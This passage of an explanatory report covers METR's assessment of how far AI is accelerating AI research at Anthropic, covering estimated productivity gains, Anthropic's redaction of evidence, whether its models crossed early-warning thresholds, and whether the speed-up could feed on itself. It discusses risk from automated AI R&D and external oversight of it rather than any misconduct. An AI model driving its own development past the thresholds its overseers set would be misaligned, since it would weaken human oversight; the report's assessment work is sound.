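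METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in the speed-up of late 2025. This agrees with what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, and it counts against the idea that AI-assisted research caused the change programmers noticed that winter. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, AI makes progress 1.8 times as fast. By the formula above, that requires a productivity gain of about 4.5 times with Todd's ε and 22 times with Anthropic's. The staff's estimate of 12 times lies between them, although METR considers the informal polls behind it very weak evidence.

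The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Members of METR's team still disagree, according to the summary, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify but argued that the details would help other companies go faster too. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up research, though it is hard to determine by how much.

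Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Zvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the September system card for Opus 5.5. These figures are closer to METR's than they seem, because the August claim covered only the speed-up from AI, and METR's guess for that part is also a little under two times. METR still judged that the public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, goes further and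 thinks that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

AI can speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely. Suppose a better model makes research 10 per cent faster, and the extra progress improves the next model enough to add 5 percentage points, then 2.5, and so on. The total gain levels off at 20 per cent. If each round instead adds at least as much as the last, research keeps getting faster. In one of METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

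Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the gains to shrink. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more work, and a shortage of computing power limits how many ideas they can test. In April, Anthropic gave both reasons for thinking that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling productivity. In November, METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about these limits several times during the assessment.

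Most of AI's help with its own development still comes from people using it as an assistant, although METR saw signs that models will soon contribute more on their own. The speed-up therefore depends partly on how many researchers a company has and how much of the AI's work they can check. If models start to choose and run experiments without researchers, the 2026 estimates of ε may no longer apply, because the number of researchers will limit progress less and computing power will limit it more.
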